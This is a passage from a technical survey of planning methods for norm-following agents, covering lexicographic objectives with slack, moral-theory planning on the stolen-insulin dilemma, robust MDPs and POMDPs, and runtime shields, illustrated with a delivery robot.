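Wray and colleagues' remedy is to let the agent fall slightly short of the best result at one level if this helps at a lower one. In their lexicographic MDP, each objective $i$ has its own reward function and a slack $\delta_i$, the largest loss that the designer will accept in that objective. The planner solves the objectives in order of importance. After solving objective $i$, it keeps only the actions that are nearly as good as the best:

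$$A_{i+1}(s)=\Big\{a\in A_i(s)\ :\ \max_{a'\in A_i(s)}Q_i(s,a')-Q_i(s,a)\le\eta_i\Big\}.$$

Here $A_i(s)$ is the set of actions still available in state $s$, and $Q_i(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ for objective $i$. The next objective is then optimised by value iteration over the remaining actions only. If every step loses at most $\eta_i$, the discounted total loss is at most

$$\eta_i+\gamma\eta_i+\gamma^2\eta_i+\dots=\frac{\eta_i}{1-\gamma},$$

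so setting $\eta_i=(1-\gamma)\delta_i$ keeps it within the slack.

The order of the objectives can also depend on the state. In Wray and colleagues' example, a car can drive itself on some roads. If the driver is tired, the planner prioritizes those roads and allows no slack. If the driver is alert, it prioritizes travel time but allows a slightly longer trip for more autonomous driving. *Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray and Zilberstein, 2015) extends this model, including slack, to hidden states.

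Allowing the same small loss at every step is simple to compute but can waste most of the slack. Miura, Wray and Zilberstein (2022), in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, report that the resulting policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. They instead measure slack over the whole run, from the starting state. Their planner finds the lowest achievable cost $V_1^*$ for the most important objective, then minimises the next cost subject to $V_1\le V_1^*+\delta_1$, and continues down the list. Each constrained problem always has a solution, because some policy achieves the cost to which the slack is added.

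For the delivery robot, the lowest achievable probability of a violation is zero. A slack of 0.02 over the whole run is therefore equivalent to the chance constraint of 0.02, and the robot again randomises between taking one reading and two. If the slack instead applied at each decision, the robot could enter only after two "empty" readings, as under Ho and colleagues' stricter constraint.

Miura and colleagues show that slack, like a cost budget, can make randomising necessary. A strict ranking avoids this. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a lexicographic MDP without slack has a policy that is optimal from every starting state, as an ordinary MDP does. Adding slack over the whole run removes this guarantee.

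Slack is also flawed because it limits how much the agent may lose at the higher level but sets no minimum for what it must gain in return. With a slack of 0.02, the delivery robot would accept the full extra risk of waking someone to earn a tenth of a point. A penalty would prevent this, because it makes the acceptable risk depend on the size of the gain.

Other versions change what counts as good enough, or how costs combine. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes slack, measured from the best achievable value, from a fixed threshold above which all actions are acceptable. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) lets the top objective be the highest single cost in a run rather than the sum. Under this objective, repeated minor violations cannot add up to a grave one, but after one grave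 violation, further violations of the same severity add nothing, as with the flag in a chance constraint.

### Uncertainty about the ranking

All of these methods assume that the designer knows how to rank the violations. The delivery robot's owner, the building manager and the person asleep may disagree about whether waking someone is worse than delivering medicine late. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2025) plan with several moral theories that may conflict. They reject expected utility as the only standard, partly because it leads to the additive fallacy.

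The Multi-Moral Markov Decision Process is an MDP with a starting state, a fixed number of steps and a set of moral theories. Each theory can use its own kind of information. For example, utilitarianism uses numerical values for outcomes, while an absolute ban on stealing uses only whether a theft occurs. The people responsible for the system rank the theories and may give several the same rank if they have no preference or are unsure.

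Kolker and colleagues choose between policies by adapting the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's procedure of hypothetical retrospection. The decision-maker imagines looking back on a decision from each of its possible outcomes. Suppose a company can either make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives. The company can still defend choosing the research if it fails, because it accepted a reasonable risk. If it makes the beauty product, critics can point to the lives the drug might have saved.

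Formally, each possible outcome of a policy provides an argument for that policy. Under a given theory, an outcome of policy $\pi$ counts against an outcome of policy $\pi'$ if

- the outcome of $\pi$ is better according to the theory, and
- $\pi$ also had the better expected result beforehand.

The objection fails if a higher-ranked theory favours $\pi'$. A policy's non-acceptability is the sum, over the theories, of the probability that it leads to an outcome open to such an objection. The planner chooses the policy with the lowest non-acceptability. It excludes randomised policies, partly because Kolker and colleagues think randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions.

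### The stolen insulin

The test case is a dilemma from the legal philosopher Jules Coleman. Hal is diabetic and has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but he does not have her permission to take it. In a small version, Hal's next delivery is two hours away. If he waits, he dies with probability 0.6 in each hour, so he survives with probability $0.4^2=0.16$. If he steals the insulin, the probabilities are 0.6 that both live, 0.15 that only Hal dies, 0.15 that only Carla dies, and 0.1 that both die.

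If each death counts as −10, stealing has an expected utility of −5 and waiting −8.4. Under utilitarianism, every outcome in which Hal waits and dies is therefore open to objection, so waiting has a non-acceptability of 0.84. Stealing has a non-acceptability of 1.0 because all its outcomes are open to objection under the absolute ban. Kolker and colleagues' formula would count each objecting argument separately, but their worked figures count each theory once. Hal should wait if the two theories have equal rank and steal if utilitarianism ranks higher.

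The verdict for equal ranks shows a bias in the method. Stealing breaks the ban in every outcome, so it scores 1.0 however trivial the theft. Waiting scores only the probability that Hal dies, so even if that were 99.9%, the verdict would still be to wait. Equal rank was meant to reflect that nobody knows which theory is right, but in this case the method always favors the ban.

The planner first searches forward from the starting state and discards any policy if another does at least as well on every theory and better on at least one. It then lists the possible outcomes of each remaining policy and compares them by hypothetical retrospection. Designers can also add a practical goal and a budget for reaching it. The budget prevents the agent from doing good forever without finishing its job, as an investment program would if it donated to charity until the company went bankrupt.

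Kolker and colleagues tested the planner on a longer version with ten-minute steps and a delivery after 200 minutes. Hal dies with probability 0.6 at each step without insulin. He may be arrested on the way to Carla's house, and he can leave money as compensation. The theories cover Hal's welfare, Carla's welfare, and either a ban on stealing or a ban on stealing without compensation.

| Ranking of the theories | Chosen policy | Non-acceptability |
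|---|---|---|
| Hal and Carla equal | Steal | 0.109 |
| Carla above Hal | Wait | 0 |
| Hal above Carla | Steal | 0 |
| Hal, Carla and the ban on stealing equal | Steal | 0.237 |
| Hal and the ban on uncompensated stealing equal, Carla below | Steal and leave the larger sum | 0.147 |

With equal ranks, the ban no longer prevails. Hal seldom lives long enough to take the insulin, so most outcomes of the stealing policy involve no theft, and the ban adds only 0.128 to that policy's score. The method gives an absolute rule less weight when the agent is likely to fail before breaking it. Kolker and colleagues say that non-acceptability partly recovers when the ban allows compensation. But they also ranked Hal above Carla in that test, so the lower figure does not isolate the effect of compensation.

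Each test took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop, for a problem with 286 combinations of state and time. The search had to examine at least 84% of those combinations. In larger problems, many policies may survive the first stage, and the number of possible outcomes for each policy can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Kolker and colleagues recommend the planner only for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

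## Policies that hold up when the probabilities are wrong

Kolker and colleagues' planner uses exact probabilities, such as Hal's 0.6 chance of dying in each step without insulin. Designers have to estimate these numbers, and the estimates go out of date as wheels wear and sensors get dirty. The delivery robot's miss rate of 0.1 might come from a trial in which the sensor missed three sleepers out of thirty. A sensor with a true miss rate of 0.05 or 0.2 could easily produce the same result.

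### Robust MDPs

A robust MDP replaces the single transition function of an MDP with an uncertainty set $\mathcal P$, which contains every transition function the planner considers possible. Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, state the usual goal as finding the policy with the best worst case:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

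Researchers often describe this as a game. The agent chooses a policy, and an imaginary opponent called nature chooses the model from $\mathcal P$ in which that policy does worst. The policy's expected reward in that model is a guaranteed minimum for every model in the set. If the true model is outside the set, the guarantee doesn't apply. A larger set therefore gives more protection, but it usually lowers the guaranteed reward.

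A common choice is to put an interval around each estimated probability. If nature can choose the probabilities for each state and action separately, the best worst-case value satisfies

$$V^*(s)=\max_a\ \min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V^*(s')\Big],$$

where $\mathcal P_{s,a}$ is the set of possible probabilities for the next state after action $a$ in state $s$. This is the ordinary Bellman equation with a minimum added, and value iteration solves it in the same way. With intervals, the minimum is easy to find. The planner sorts the possible next states by value and moves as much probability as the intervals allow from the best ones to the worst ones.

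In *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs*, Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) analyse policy iteration, a related method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. They consider intervals centred on each estimate. For a fixed discount factor, they prove that the method finds the exact optimum in a number of arithmetic steps that grows only polynomially with the numbers of states and actions.

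### Rectangularity

The worst-case Bellman equation depends on rectangularity, which means that the choice of transition probabilities in one state does not restrict the choice in other states. An s-rectangular set allows the probabilities for different actions in the same state to be linked, while an (s,a)-rectangular set requires them to be chosen independently for each action.

Without rectangularity, finding the best policy is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast algorithm that works in every case. The planner has to consider all the states together instead of one at a time, because the most damaging probabilities in one state may be possible only if those in other states are harmless.

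Asadi and colleagues point out that (s,a)-rectangularity fits cases where the designer estimates the probabilities for each state and action from separate samples. It fits less well when several probabilities have a common cause. Suppose the delivery robot has a worn wheel that makes it drift to one side, but nobody knows which. A rectangular set that allows both directions also allows the direction to change from one state to the next, so in the worst case the robot drifts towards every open door it passes.

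*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example of how much (s,a)-rectangularity can lower the guaranteed reward. One action leads to a good state with probability $p$, which can be anything from 0 to 1, and to a bad state otherwise. A second action has these probabilities reversed. The good state gives a reward of 1 and the bad state gives 0, and the agent then returns to the start. An agent that chooses its action by tossing a fair coin reaches the good state half the time, whatever $p$ is. But (s,a)-rectangularity allows $p$ to differ between the two actions, so in the worst case both lead to the bad state and the guaranteed reward is zero.

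An s-rectangular set avoids the problem in this example because it keeps the link between the two actions. But the agent may then need to randomise, as it does here, whereas under (s,a)-rectangularity some deterministic policy is always optimal.

### The delivery robot with an uncertain sensor

Suppose the delivery robot's owner knows only that the sensor's miss rate $m$ is between 0.05 and 0.2. The other numbers are the same as before. If the robot reads the sensor once and enters if the reading is "empty", it violates the norm with probability $0.3m$. If it reads up to twice and enters only if both readings are "empty", the probability is $0.3m^2$.

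With a bound of 0.02 and a miss rate of 0.1, the best policy was a mixture that used one reading with probability 0.63 and two otherwise. If the miss rate is really 0.2, that mixture violates the norm with probability

$$0.63\times 0.06+0.37\times 0.012\approx 0.042,$$

which is more than twice the bound. The mixture met the bound exactly in the nominal model, so any miss rate above 0.1 breaks it. If the robot always requires two "empty" readings, the probability is at most 0.012. The robot can still mix the two policies and meet the bound at every possible miss rate, but it may use the single reading only with probability 1/6. In the nominal model, this lowers the expected reward from 6.94 to about 6.4.

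A limit on the risk when the robot enters is harder to meet. With a miss rate of 0.2, the probability that someone is asleep after two "empty" readings is 0.026. If the limit is 0.02, the robot has to take the detour.

Now suppose the owner sets no bound but gives the robot a penalty of 40 for entering while someone is asleep. The expected rewards after subtracting the penalty are:

| Policy | Miss rate 0.05 | Miss rate 0.1 | Miss rate 0.2 |
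|---|---|---|---|
| Read once, enter if "empty" | 6.70 | 6.16 | 5.08 |
| Read up to twice, enter if both say "empty" | 6.19 | 6.09 | 5.74 |
| Detour | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Reading once is best in the nominal model, but its reward can fall to 5.08. The detour has the best worst case, so a robust planner always chooses it, even though reading once is better than the detour whenever the miss rate is below about 0.115. Before accepting the detour, the owner might test the sensor more thoroughly. If the tests showed that the miss rate was at most 0.1, the robust planner would also choose to read once.

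All these figures assume that the two readings err independently. If a blanket makes both fail together, the policy of reading twice violates the norm with probability $0.3\times 0.1=0.03$ instead of 0.003. Widening the interval a little would not protect against this, because a second miss is certain after a first, whereas the interval allows a probability of at most 0.2. To cover this case, the designer has to add the blanket to the hidden state, so that the model allows both readings to fail for the same reason.

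### The worst model for reward and the worst for compliance

If the owner sets a bound instead of a penalty, the planner has to consider two worst cases, one for reward and one for norm violations. When the robot reads the sensor once, its expected reward without any penalty is 7.30 at a miss rate of 0.05 and 7.48 at a miss rate of 0.2. The reward is higher with the worse sensor because the robot enters the room more often. The worst model for reward therefore has the best sensor. A planner that checked the norm only in that model would find a violation probability of 0.015, when the true probability could be 0.06.

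Correlated errors have a similar effect. If the second reading always repeats the first, including its false alarms, the policy of reading up to twice violates the norm ten times as often, but its expected reward rises from 6.214 to 6.77.

The planner should therefore let nature choose one model for the reward and another for the constraint:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P}\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{P\in\mathcal P}\Pr\nolimits_{\pi,P}(\text{Viol})\le\delta.$$

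Both guarantees hold, but the two guaranteed values may be impossible to get together. No sensor gives the robot both a reward of 7.30 and a violation probability of 0.06. With a penalty, the worst case must use a single model for both reward and violations, but the guarantee then covers only the reward minus the penalty and does not limit violations.

### Best-effort policies

Abate and colleagues think that planning against an opponent is often too cautious, since wind, for example, does not change to spoil a drone's plans. They also point out that several policies may tie for the best worst-case performance but perform very differently in other models.

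In one example, the agent tries to reach a state that brings a reward. One action succeeds with probability $\xi$ and another with probability $2\xi$, where $\xi$ is between 0 and 0.5. In the worst case, $\xi$ is zero and both actions are worthless, so an ordinary robust planner ranks them equally. But the second is better whenever $\xi$ is above zero. At $\xi=0.25$ with a discount factor of 0.9, always choosing the second action is worth 4.5, while always choosing the first is worth about 2.9.

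One policy strictly dominates another if it does at least as well in every model in the uncertainty set and better in at least one. A policy is best-effort if no other policy strictly dominates it. Abate and colleagues look for a policy that is best-effort and also has the best worst case. They prove that one always exists in an s-rectangular robust MDP, and they find it as follows:

1. Find all the policies with the best worst case. If there is only one, it is also best-effort.
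2. If there are several, keep those that do best in the most favourable model.
3. If several still remain, compare how quickly their values rise as the model moves away from the worst case. Keep those whose values rise fastest.
4. If there are still ties, make a similar comparison starting from the most favourable model.

They tested this on grids where an agent tries to reach a goal in as few steps as possible but sometimes slips and stays where it is. The agent has two options for each move. One has a fixed probability of slipping, and the other has an unknown probability that is no higher. Both have the same worst case, but the second may turn out better. PRISM, a widely used program for analysing MDPs, tended to return whichever option came first in the input. On grids of 100 to 10,000 cells, it chose the better option in 85% to 90% of states when that option came first, but in only 21%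 to 23% when it came second. With step 2 added, it always chose the better option. This increased the running time from about 2 seconds to 4 on the small grids, and from about 50 seconds to 56 on the largest.

The method only breaks exact ties, so it doesn't help the delivery robot. With a penalty of 40, only the detour has the best worst case, so it is also best-effort. Abate and colleagues suggest extending the method to policies whose worst case is nearly as good as the best one. This would resemble the slack that Wray and colleagues allow between objectives. The robot could then read twice if its owner accepted a guarantee of 5.74 instead of 6.

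### Robust POMDPs

When the state is hidden as well, an agent with uncertain probabilities no longer has a single belief state. After one "empty" reading, the delivery robot's probability for a sleeper could be anything from 0.026 to 0.097, depending on the miss rate. The guarantee also depends on what the designer assumes about nature. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) shows that earlier researchers made different assumptions about nature, often without stating them.

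One assumption concerns whether nature chooses the probabilities once or can change them at every step. Bovy and colleagues call this stickiness and illustrate it with a delivery drone:

- A dented blade makes the drone drift with an unknown but fixed probability, so nature should choose once.
- Wind changes during the flight, so nature should be able to choose again at each step.
- A town is deciding where to put monitors that detect drones in no-fly zones. The probability of detection can change until the town settles on their positions, and then it stays fixed.

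In an MDP with an (s,a)-rectangular set, the best guaranteed reward is the same whether nature chooses the probabilities once or can change them later. The agent has an optimal policy that uses only the present state, so nature can't lower the reward by changing the probabilities when the agent returns to a state. In a POMDP, the agent usually needs memory, and nature can exploit this. In one of Bovy and colleagues' examples, the best guaranteed reward is $66\tfrac{2}{3}$ if nature chooses once and $65\tfrac{1}{2}$ if it can change its choice.

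If the delivery robot reads up to twice and the miss rate is fixed, its expected reward before any penalty is at least 6.213. If the rate can change between readings, the expected reward can fall to 6.184. This happens when the miss rate is high for the first reading, which makes the robot more likely to take a second and lose reward for it, and low for the second, which makes the robot more likely to take the detour anyway. The highest violation probability is 0.012 in both cases, because it requires a high miss rate on both readings, which a fixed rate also allows.

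The order of play can matter much more. In another example, the agent has two actions, and nature chooses a number between 0.1 and 0.9 that affects both. If nature sees the agent's action first, it can choose the worst number for that action, and the agent is guaranteed only 30. If nature has to choose first, the agent can randomise and guarantee itself 150. Likewise, the coin toss in Grand-Clément's example helps only if nature does not see how the coin lands.

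Designers also have to decide what nature can observe. If it sees the hidden state, it can respond to facts the agent doesn't know. Giving nature more information or more freedom can lower the guaranteed reward but never raise it. A cautious designer might still do so when the source of the errors is unclear.

Bovy and colleagues prove that a best guaranteed reward always exists if the task lasts a fixed number of steps, but they leave the question open for endless tasks with discounting.

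### Robust finite-state controllers

Finite-state controllers avoid the problem of uncertain beliefs because they don't use beliefs. Once a controller is fixed, it and the POMDP together form a process in which the only choice left is nature's choice of probabilities.

*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) mentions two ways of computing such controllers. In 2021, Murat Cubuktepe and colleagues published a method for finding finite-memory policies for POMDPs with uncertain probabilities. In 2025, Maris Galesloot and colleagues proposed one that repeatedly selects a pessimistic model and computes a controller for it.

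### Temporal formulas as games against nature

In *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, Latha, Reji and colleagues (2026) study robust POMDPs where the aim is to satisfy a temporal specification, such as an LTL formula. They prove that these problems are equivalent to partially observable stochastic games, in which two players take turns and neither may see the full state.

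A robust POMDP can be turned into a game by adding a state for each pair of a state $s$ and an action $a$. When the agent takes $a$ in $s$, the game moves to the added state, where nature moves next. This construction applies when the possible probabilities form a shape with finitely many corners, as intervals do. Nature chooses among the corners, and it can produce any other probabilities in the set by randomising its choice. The game is only slightly larger than a list of the states, actions and corners, but Asadi and colleagues note that a set of intervals can have exponentially many corners.

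The opposite direction is harder to prove because the second player in a game may observe something new after the first player's move, whereas nature in a robust POMDP has to respond to the action immediately. Latha and colleagues solve this by adding a step in which the agent has only one useful action and nature can make the missing observation.

The equivalence lets them apply known results about games to robust planning. Some of these results bear directly on norms:

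| Question | Agent and nature see the state | Only nature sees the state | Neither fully sees the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the agent obey a prohibition with probability 1? | Linear time | Exponential time | Exponential time |
| Can it reach a goal with probability 1? | Linear time | Exponential time | Open |
| Can it stop violating a norm for good with probability 1? | Quadratic time | Undecidable | Undecidable |
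| Can it obey a prohibition with at least a given probability? | Decidable; no polynomial-time method known | Undecidable | Undecidable |

The last row covers a chance constraint with a bound such as 0.02 and no limit on the number of steps. "Undecidable" means no algorithm can answer the question for every model. The delivery robot's task ends after at most three steps, so this result does not apply to it. Latha and colleagues also assume that the uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular and that nature can choose again at every step. They do not test any planner.

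### How far a sensor may drift

A designer who doesn't know how wrong the probabilities might be cannot specify an uncertainty set. Kraske and colleagues reverse the problem. They start with a finished policy and a limit on how much expected reward it may lose, and ask how wrong the sensor model can be before the loss exceeds the limit. The answer is the largest radius $r$ such that the policy stays within the limit whenever every observation probability is within $r$ of its nominal value. They find it by bisection:

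1. Compute the policy's value in the nominal model. Begin with 0 as the lower end of the search and 1 as the upper end.
2. Try the value of $r$ halfway between the two ends.
3. Compute the policy's lowest value over all sensor models within $r$ of the nominal one.
4. If the loss is within the limit, make $r$ the new lower end. Otherwise make it the new upper end. Repeat until the ends are almost equal.

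This works because a larger radius only adds models, so the worst loss cannot become smaller.

Step 3 can take exponential time if the sensor's error rates are unknown but fixed, and only polynomial time if they can change during the run. Kraske and colleagues prove that, with changing rates, nature's worst-case choices need to depend only on the controller's memory state, not the whole history. Changing rates give nature more freedom, so the radius they allow is never larger than the radius for fixed rates. A designer can therefore use the faster calculation as a cautious estimate of the fixed-rate radius.

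The two versions differ in an example about a rover that must decide whether to cross some sand. It can cross if the grains are large and smooth or small and angular, and it checks size first and then texture. If the grains are large and angular, the rover would get stuck. After correctly observing large grains, it will wrongly decide to cross if it misreads them as smooth. After wrongly observing small grains, it will wrongly decide to cross if it correctly sees them as angular. With fixed error rates, making one mistake more likely makes the other less likely. With changing rates, both can become more likely. If the policy may lose at most 10% of its value, the radius is 0.1078 with fixed rates and 0.1006 with changing ones.

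Kraske and colleagues also ran the faster version on three standard test problems. One involves a tiger behind one of two doors, one a rover that samples rocks, and one a baby whose crying is an unreliable sign of hunger. The radius depended strongly on the problem:

| Permitted loss | Tiger | Rock sampling | Baby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0031 | 0.1413 | 0.0268 |
| 25% | 0.0149 | 0.7063 | 0.1405 |
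| 45% | 0.0260 | 1 | 0.2622 |
| 85% | 0.0469 | 1 | 0.4980 |

In the tiger problem, changes of less than half a percentage point in the sensor's probabilities can reduce the reward by 5%. In rock sampling, the sensor matters so little that even the worst one reduces the reward by only about 35%. To check these results, Kraske and colleagues sampled at least 100,000 extreme sensor models for each problem, and none caused a larger loss than the method allowed.

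The faster version handled a rock-sampling problem with 16,385 states in about half an hour. The version for fixed error rates took about three and a half hours on one with 6,273 states and ran out of memory on a tiger problem with only 14 states.

Another test resembles a norm more closely because it limited how many faulty parts an inspection system could accept. One policy was designed for a measuring machine that is 99% accurate and another for one that is about 90% accurate. Both accepted about one faulty part in a hundred under normal conditions, but the policy for the less accurate machine tolerated much more measurement error.

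If the delivery robot reads up to twice and the bound is 0.02, the highest acceptable miss rate $m$ satisfies $0.3m^2=0.02$, so $m\approx 0.258$. The miss rate can therefore rise by about 0.158 from its nominal value. False alarms can also become more frequent, but they only send the robot on the detour.

The method assumes that the transition probabilities are correct and that the sensor never reports anything that is impossible in the nominal model. If the nominal model has no false alarms, for instance, the method does not allow for any. It also leaves out errors that make successive readings fail together.

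### What norms require in addition

These works deal with general rewards or temporal formulas, not norms, so a designer has to add the norms to the model.

A chance constraint is the easiest to add. To use Kraske and colleagues' method, for example, the designer can set the ordinary rewards to zero, add the flag that records the first violation, and give a reward of −1 when the flag changes. Without discounting, the policy's value is then minus the probability of a violation. The delivery robot's policy of reading up to twice has a nominal value of −0.003, so a bound of 0.02 on that probability lets the value fall by 0.017.

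The designer also has to decide which facts about the norm are uncertain. The probability that someone is asleep matters as much as the miss rate. Bovy and colleagues show how to turn uncertain observation probabilities into uncertain transitions, so a single uncertainty set can cover both the sensor and the wheels. The designer can include an uncertain starting probability in the same set by adding a first step that determines whether the room is occupied.

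Deadlines require a product MDP, which changes what rectangularity means. The same place in the corridor now appears once for each state of the automaton. If nature chooses the probabilities independently in each copy, it can make the wheels slip more often when the robot has one step left to reply than when it has two. This makes sense if the floor may change from one moment to the next, but it is too pessimistic if the wheels have a fixed defect. To rule this out, the designer has to link the copies, which removes the rectangularity that made the problem tractable.

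Repair duties and severity rankings need further work. As in an ordinary MDP, a single formula for all the norms gives the robot no reason to report a violation. A robust planner would therefore need a separate penalty for each norm or level of severity, and the worst model could be different for each. For instance, the robot may wake the most people in a model where its microphone always detects that it has woken someone, but fail to report most often in a model where the microphone rarely does.

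## Checking actions during execution

A robust policy has a guarantee only for the models in its uncertainty set, and many agents have no guarantee at all. If a robot learned its policy by trial and error, the policy may be a neural network that nobody can check rule by rule. Policies also go out of date, so if the building manager adds a norm on Tuesday, a policy computed on Monday won't account for it. And a sensor can develop a fault that the model doesn't include, such as the loose cable that makes every reading "empty".

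A separate program can check each action just before the robot takes it, but this program also needs reliable information. If it uses only the same sensor as the policy, and that sensor has a loose cable, it receives the same wrong readings and will approve the same mistakes.

### Shields under partial observation

A shield blocks actions that could break a specification and lets the agent choose among the rest. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Tappler (2022) credits Alshiekh and colleagues with proposing shields for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Jansen and colleagues then computed shields for MDPs by looking a limited number of steps ahead. Pranger and colleagues recomputed the shield at regular intervals, using the agent's experience to correct the transition probabilities.

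Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, combined shields with deep reinforcement learning in POMDPs. Their shield tracks the belief support and works as follows:

1. The designer lists which transitions and observations are possible, without giving their probabilities, and marks the states to avoid and the states to reach.
2. Before the agent acts, a program finds the winning supports. A support is winning if some policy that starts from it has probability zero of entering a state to avoid and probability 1 of reaching the goal.
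3. During execution, the shield updates the current support $B$. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the new support is
$$B'=\{s' : O(s',a,o)>0 \text{ and } T(s,a,s')>0 \text{ for some } s\in B\}.$$
4. For each available action, the shield works out which support would follow each possible observation. It allows the action only if all these supports are winning.
5. The agent chooses one of the allowed actions, and the shield goes back to step 3.

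The shield can ignore probabilities because a policy that wins from one belief also wins from every other belief with the same support. For a prohibition without a goal, one can do step 2 by listing all supports that contain no forbidden state, deleting those from which no action is sure to lead to a support still on the list, and repeating the deletion until nothing changes. Carr and colleagues use a faster method that relies on a program for solving logical formulas.

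For a prohibition, the guarantee holds if the designer's list includes every transition that can happen. Extra transitions only make the shield more cautious. For a goal, the list must be exact, because the agent might otherwise rely on a transition that does not exist. The shield cannot make the agent pursue the goal. An agent that keeps trying all the allowed actions will reach the goal with probability 1, but there is no limit on how long this takes.

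The tests used six small grid simulations, in which an agent had to, for example, cross a maze of traps or escape from a faster robot. The following figures are for one learning method over 5,000 attempts, averaged over the six simulations, with at most one violation per attempt:

| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
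| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

The zeros follow from the theorem because the simulated world matched the designer's list exactly. They confirm that the software works, but they don't measure how often a real designer would leave something off the list.

The last two rows concern what an agent learns with a shield. When Carr and colleagues switched the shield off suddenly, the agent often took the actions it had blocked, because it had never experienced their consequences. When they phased the shield out, the agent occasionally took such an action, received a negative reward and learned to avoid it. Shields also sped up learning in most of the simulations. In the maze, an agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps on average without a shield. With one, it could not crash and reached the exit after about 47 steps, so it collected the reward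 it needed to learn from. Telling the agent the current support without blocking any actions helped less and did not prevent violations.

### Splitting a shield into parts

The number of supports can grow exponentially with the number of states, and so can the work in step 2. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides the model into smaller ones, such as the four quarters of a grid, and computes a shield for each. Each submodel also includes the states that the agent could enter by leaving it. In the submodel, the agent stops at these border states, because the neighbouring submodel covers what happens next.

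During execution, each shield receives the part of the support that lies in its own submodel. The agent may take only the actions that all the shields allow:

$$\nu(B)=\bigcap_i \nu_i(B\cap S_i),$$

where $S_i$ is the set of states that submodel $i$ covers and $\nu_i$ gives the actions that its shield allows. The proof for prohibitions relies on the fact that every possible next state belongs to at least one submodel. If that state is forbidden, the submodel's shield blocks the action.

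However, the proof does not show that an allowed action always exists. If the robot might be in either of two quarters, and one shield allows only a left turn while the other allows only a right turn, the robot has no action that both shields allow.

Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu compared computing times for single and divided shields. They stopped any computation that took more than 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

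| Task | States in full model | Seconds, single shield | States in submodel | Seconds, divided shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, 16 by 16 | 257 | 6,314 | 101 | 1,504 |
| Maze, 20 by 20 | 401 | Stopped | 145 | 1,605 |
| Refuelling rover, 16 by 16 | 4,609 | Stopped | 1,235 | 860 |
| Escape, 8 by 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 | 2,501 | 213 |
| Interception, 16 by 16 | 49,235 | Stopped | 10,032 | 4,601 |

The paper claims to handle environments two orders of magnitude larger than earlier methods could, but the table does not support this. The largest model that a single shield handled has 10,368 states, and the largest full model with a reported size is less than five times as big. One escape task was larger still, but the program could not build the full model in time to count its states.

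Agents with divided shields committed no violations either. They completed 75% of their attempts during learning, compared with 90% for agents with a single shield. Both kinds of agent reached 95% afterwards. The violation counts for agents without a shield are probably not new measurements, because they are identical to those from 2022 even though the new tests cover four kinds of task instead of six. The researchers chose the divisions by hand to fit the symmetry of each grid, and suggest that a program could find good divisions by looking for regions with few connections between them.

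### When certainty is impossible

Dividing the model does not help the delivery robot. The robot's support starts as {asleep, empty}, and no reading from its imperfect sensor can rule out either state. A shield that requires certainty therefore never lets the robot enter, so it can only take the detour.

A less strict shield could allow entry when the robot's belief that someone is asleep is below 0.05. After one "empty" reading the belief is 0.051, so the shield blocks entry. After two it is 0.0067, and the robot may go in. A slightly lower estimate of the miss rate would reverse the first decision. If the owner knows only that the miss rate is between 0.05 and 0.2, the shield should use the highest belief consistent with that interval. This is 0.097 after one "empty" reading and 0.026 after two, so the robot still needs two readings.

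### Shields with estimated error rates

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, build a shield of this kind for agents that perceive their state through a neural network. They assume the designer knows the transition probabilities but has to estimate from labelled examples how often the network misreads each state. The designer starts with an ordinary shield, which lists the safe actions in each state as if the agent could see the state, and the method then adds the uncertainty about perception.

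Suppose the network gave output $o$ in $k$ of the $n$ examples from state $s$. The true rate could differ from $k/n$, so the method uses a Clopper–Pearson interval. This interval contains every rate for which the probability of a count of $k$ or more and the probability of a count of $k$ or fewer are both at least $\alpha/2$. It misses the true rate with probability at most $\alpha$, however few examples there are. The probability that any interval is wrong is at most the sum of these $\alpha$ values over all pairs of states and outputs, so all the intervals are right with probability at least some $\lambda$, which the designer can choose in advance.

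During execution, the shield has to track a whole set of beliefs. Scarbro and Mangal give an example with two states that do not change. The probability of state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. The agent then receives an output that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. The lowest possible new probability of state 1 is

$$\frac{0.4\times 0.7}{0.4\times 0.7+0.6\times 0.4}\approx 0.538,$$

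and the highest, from the opposite ends of the intervals, is about 0.871. If an action is safe only in state 1, the shield scores it at 0.538. It allows the action if this score is at least a threshold $\beta$, so it would block the action at $\beta=0.6$.

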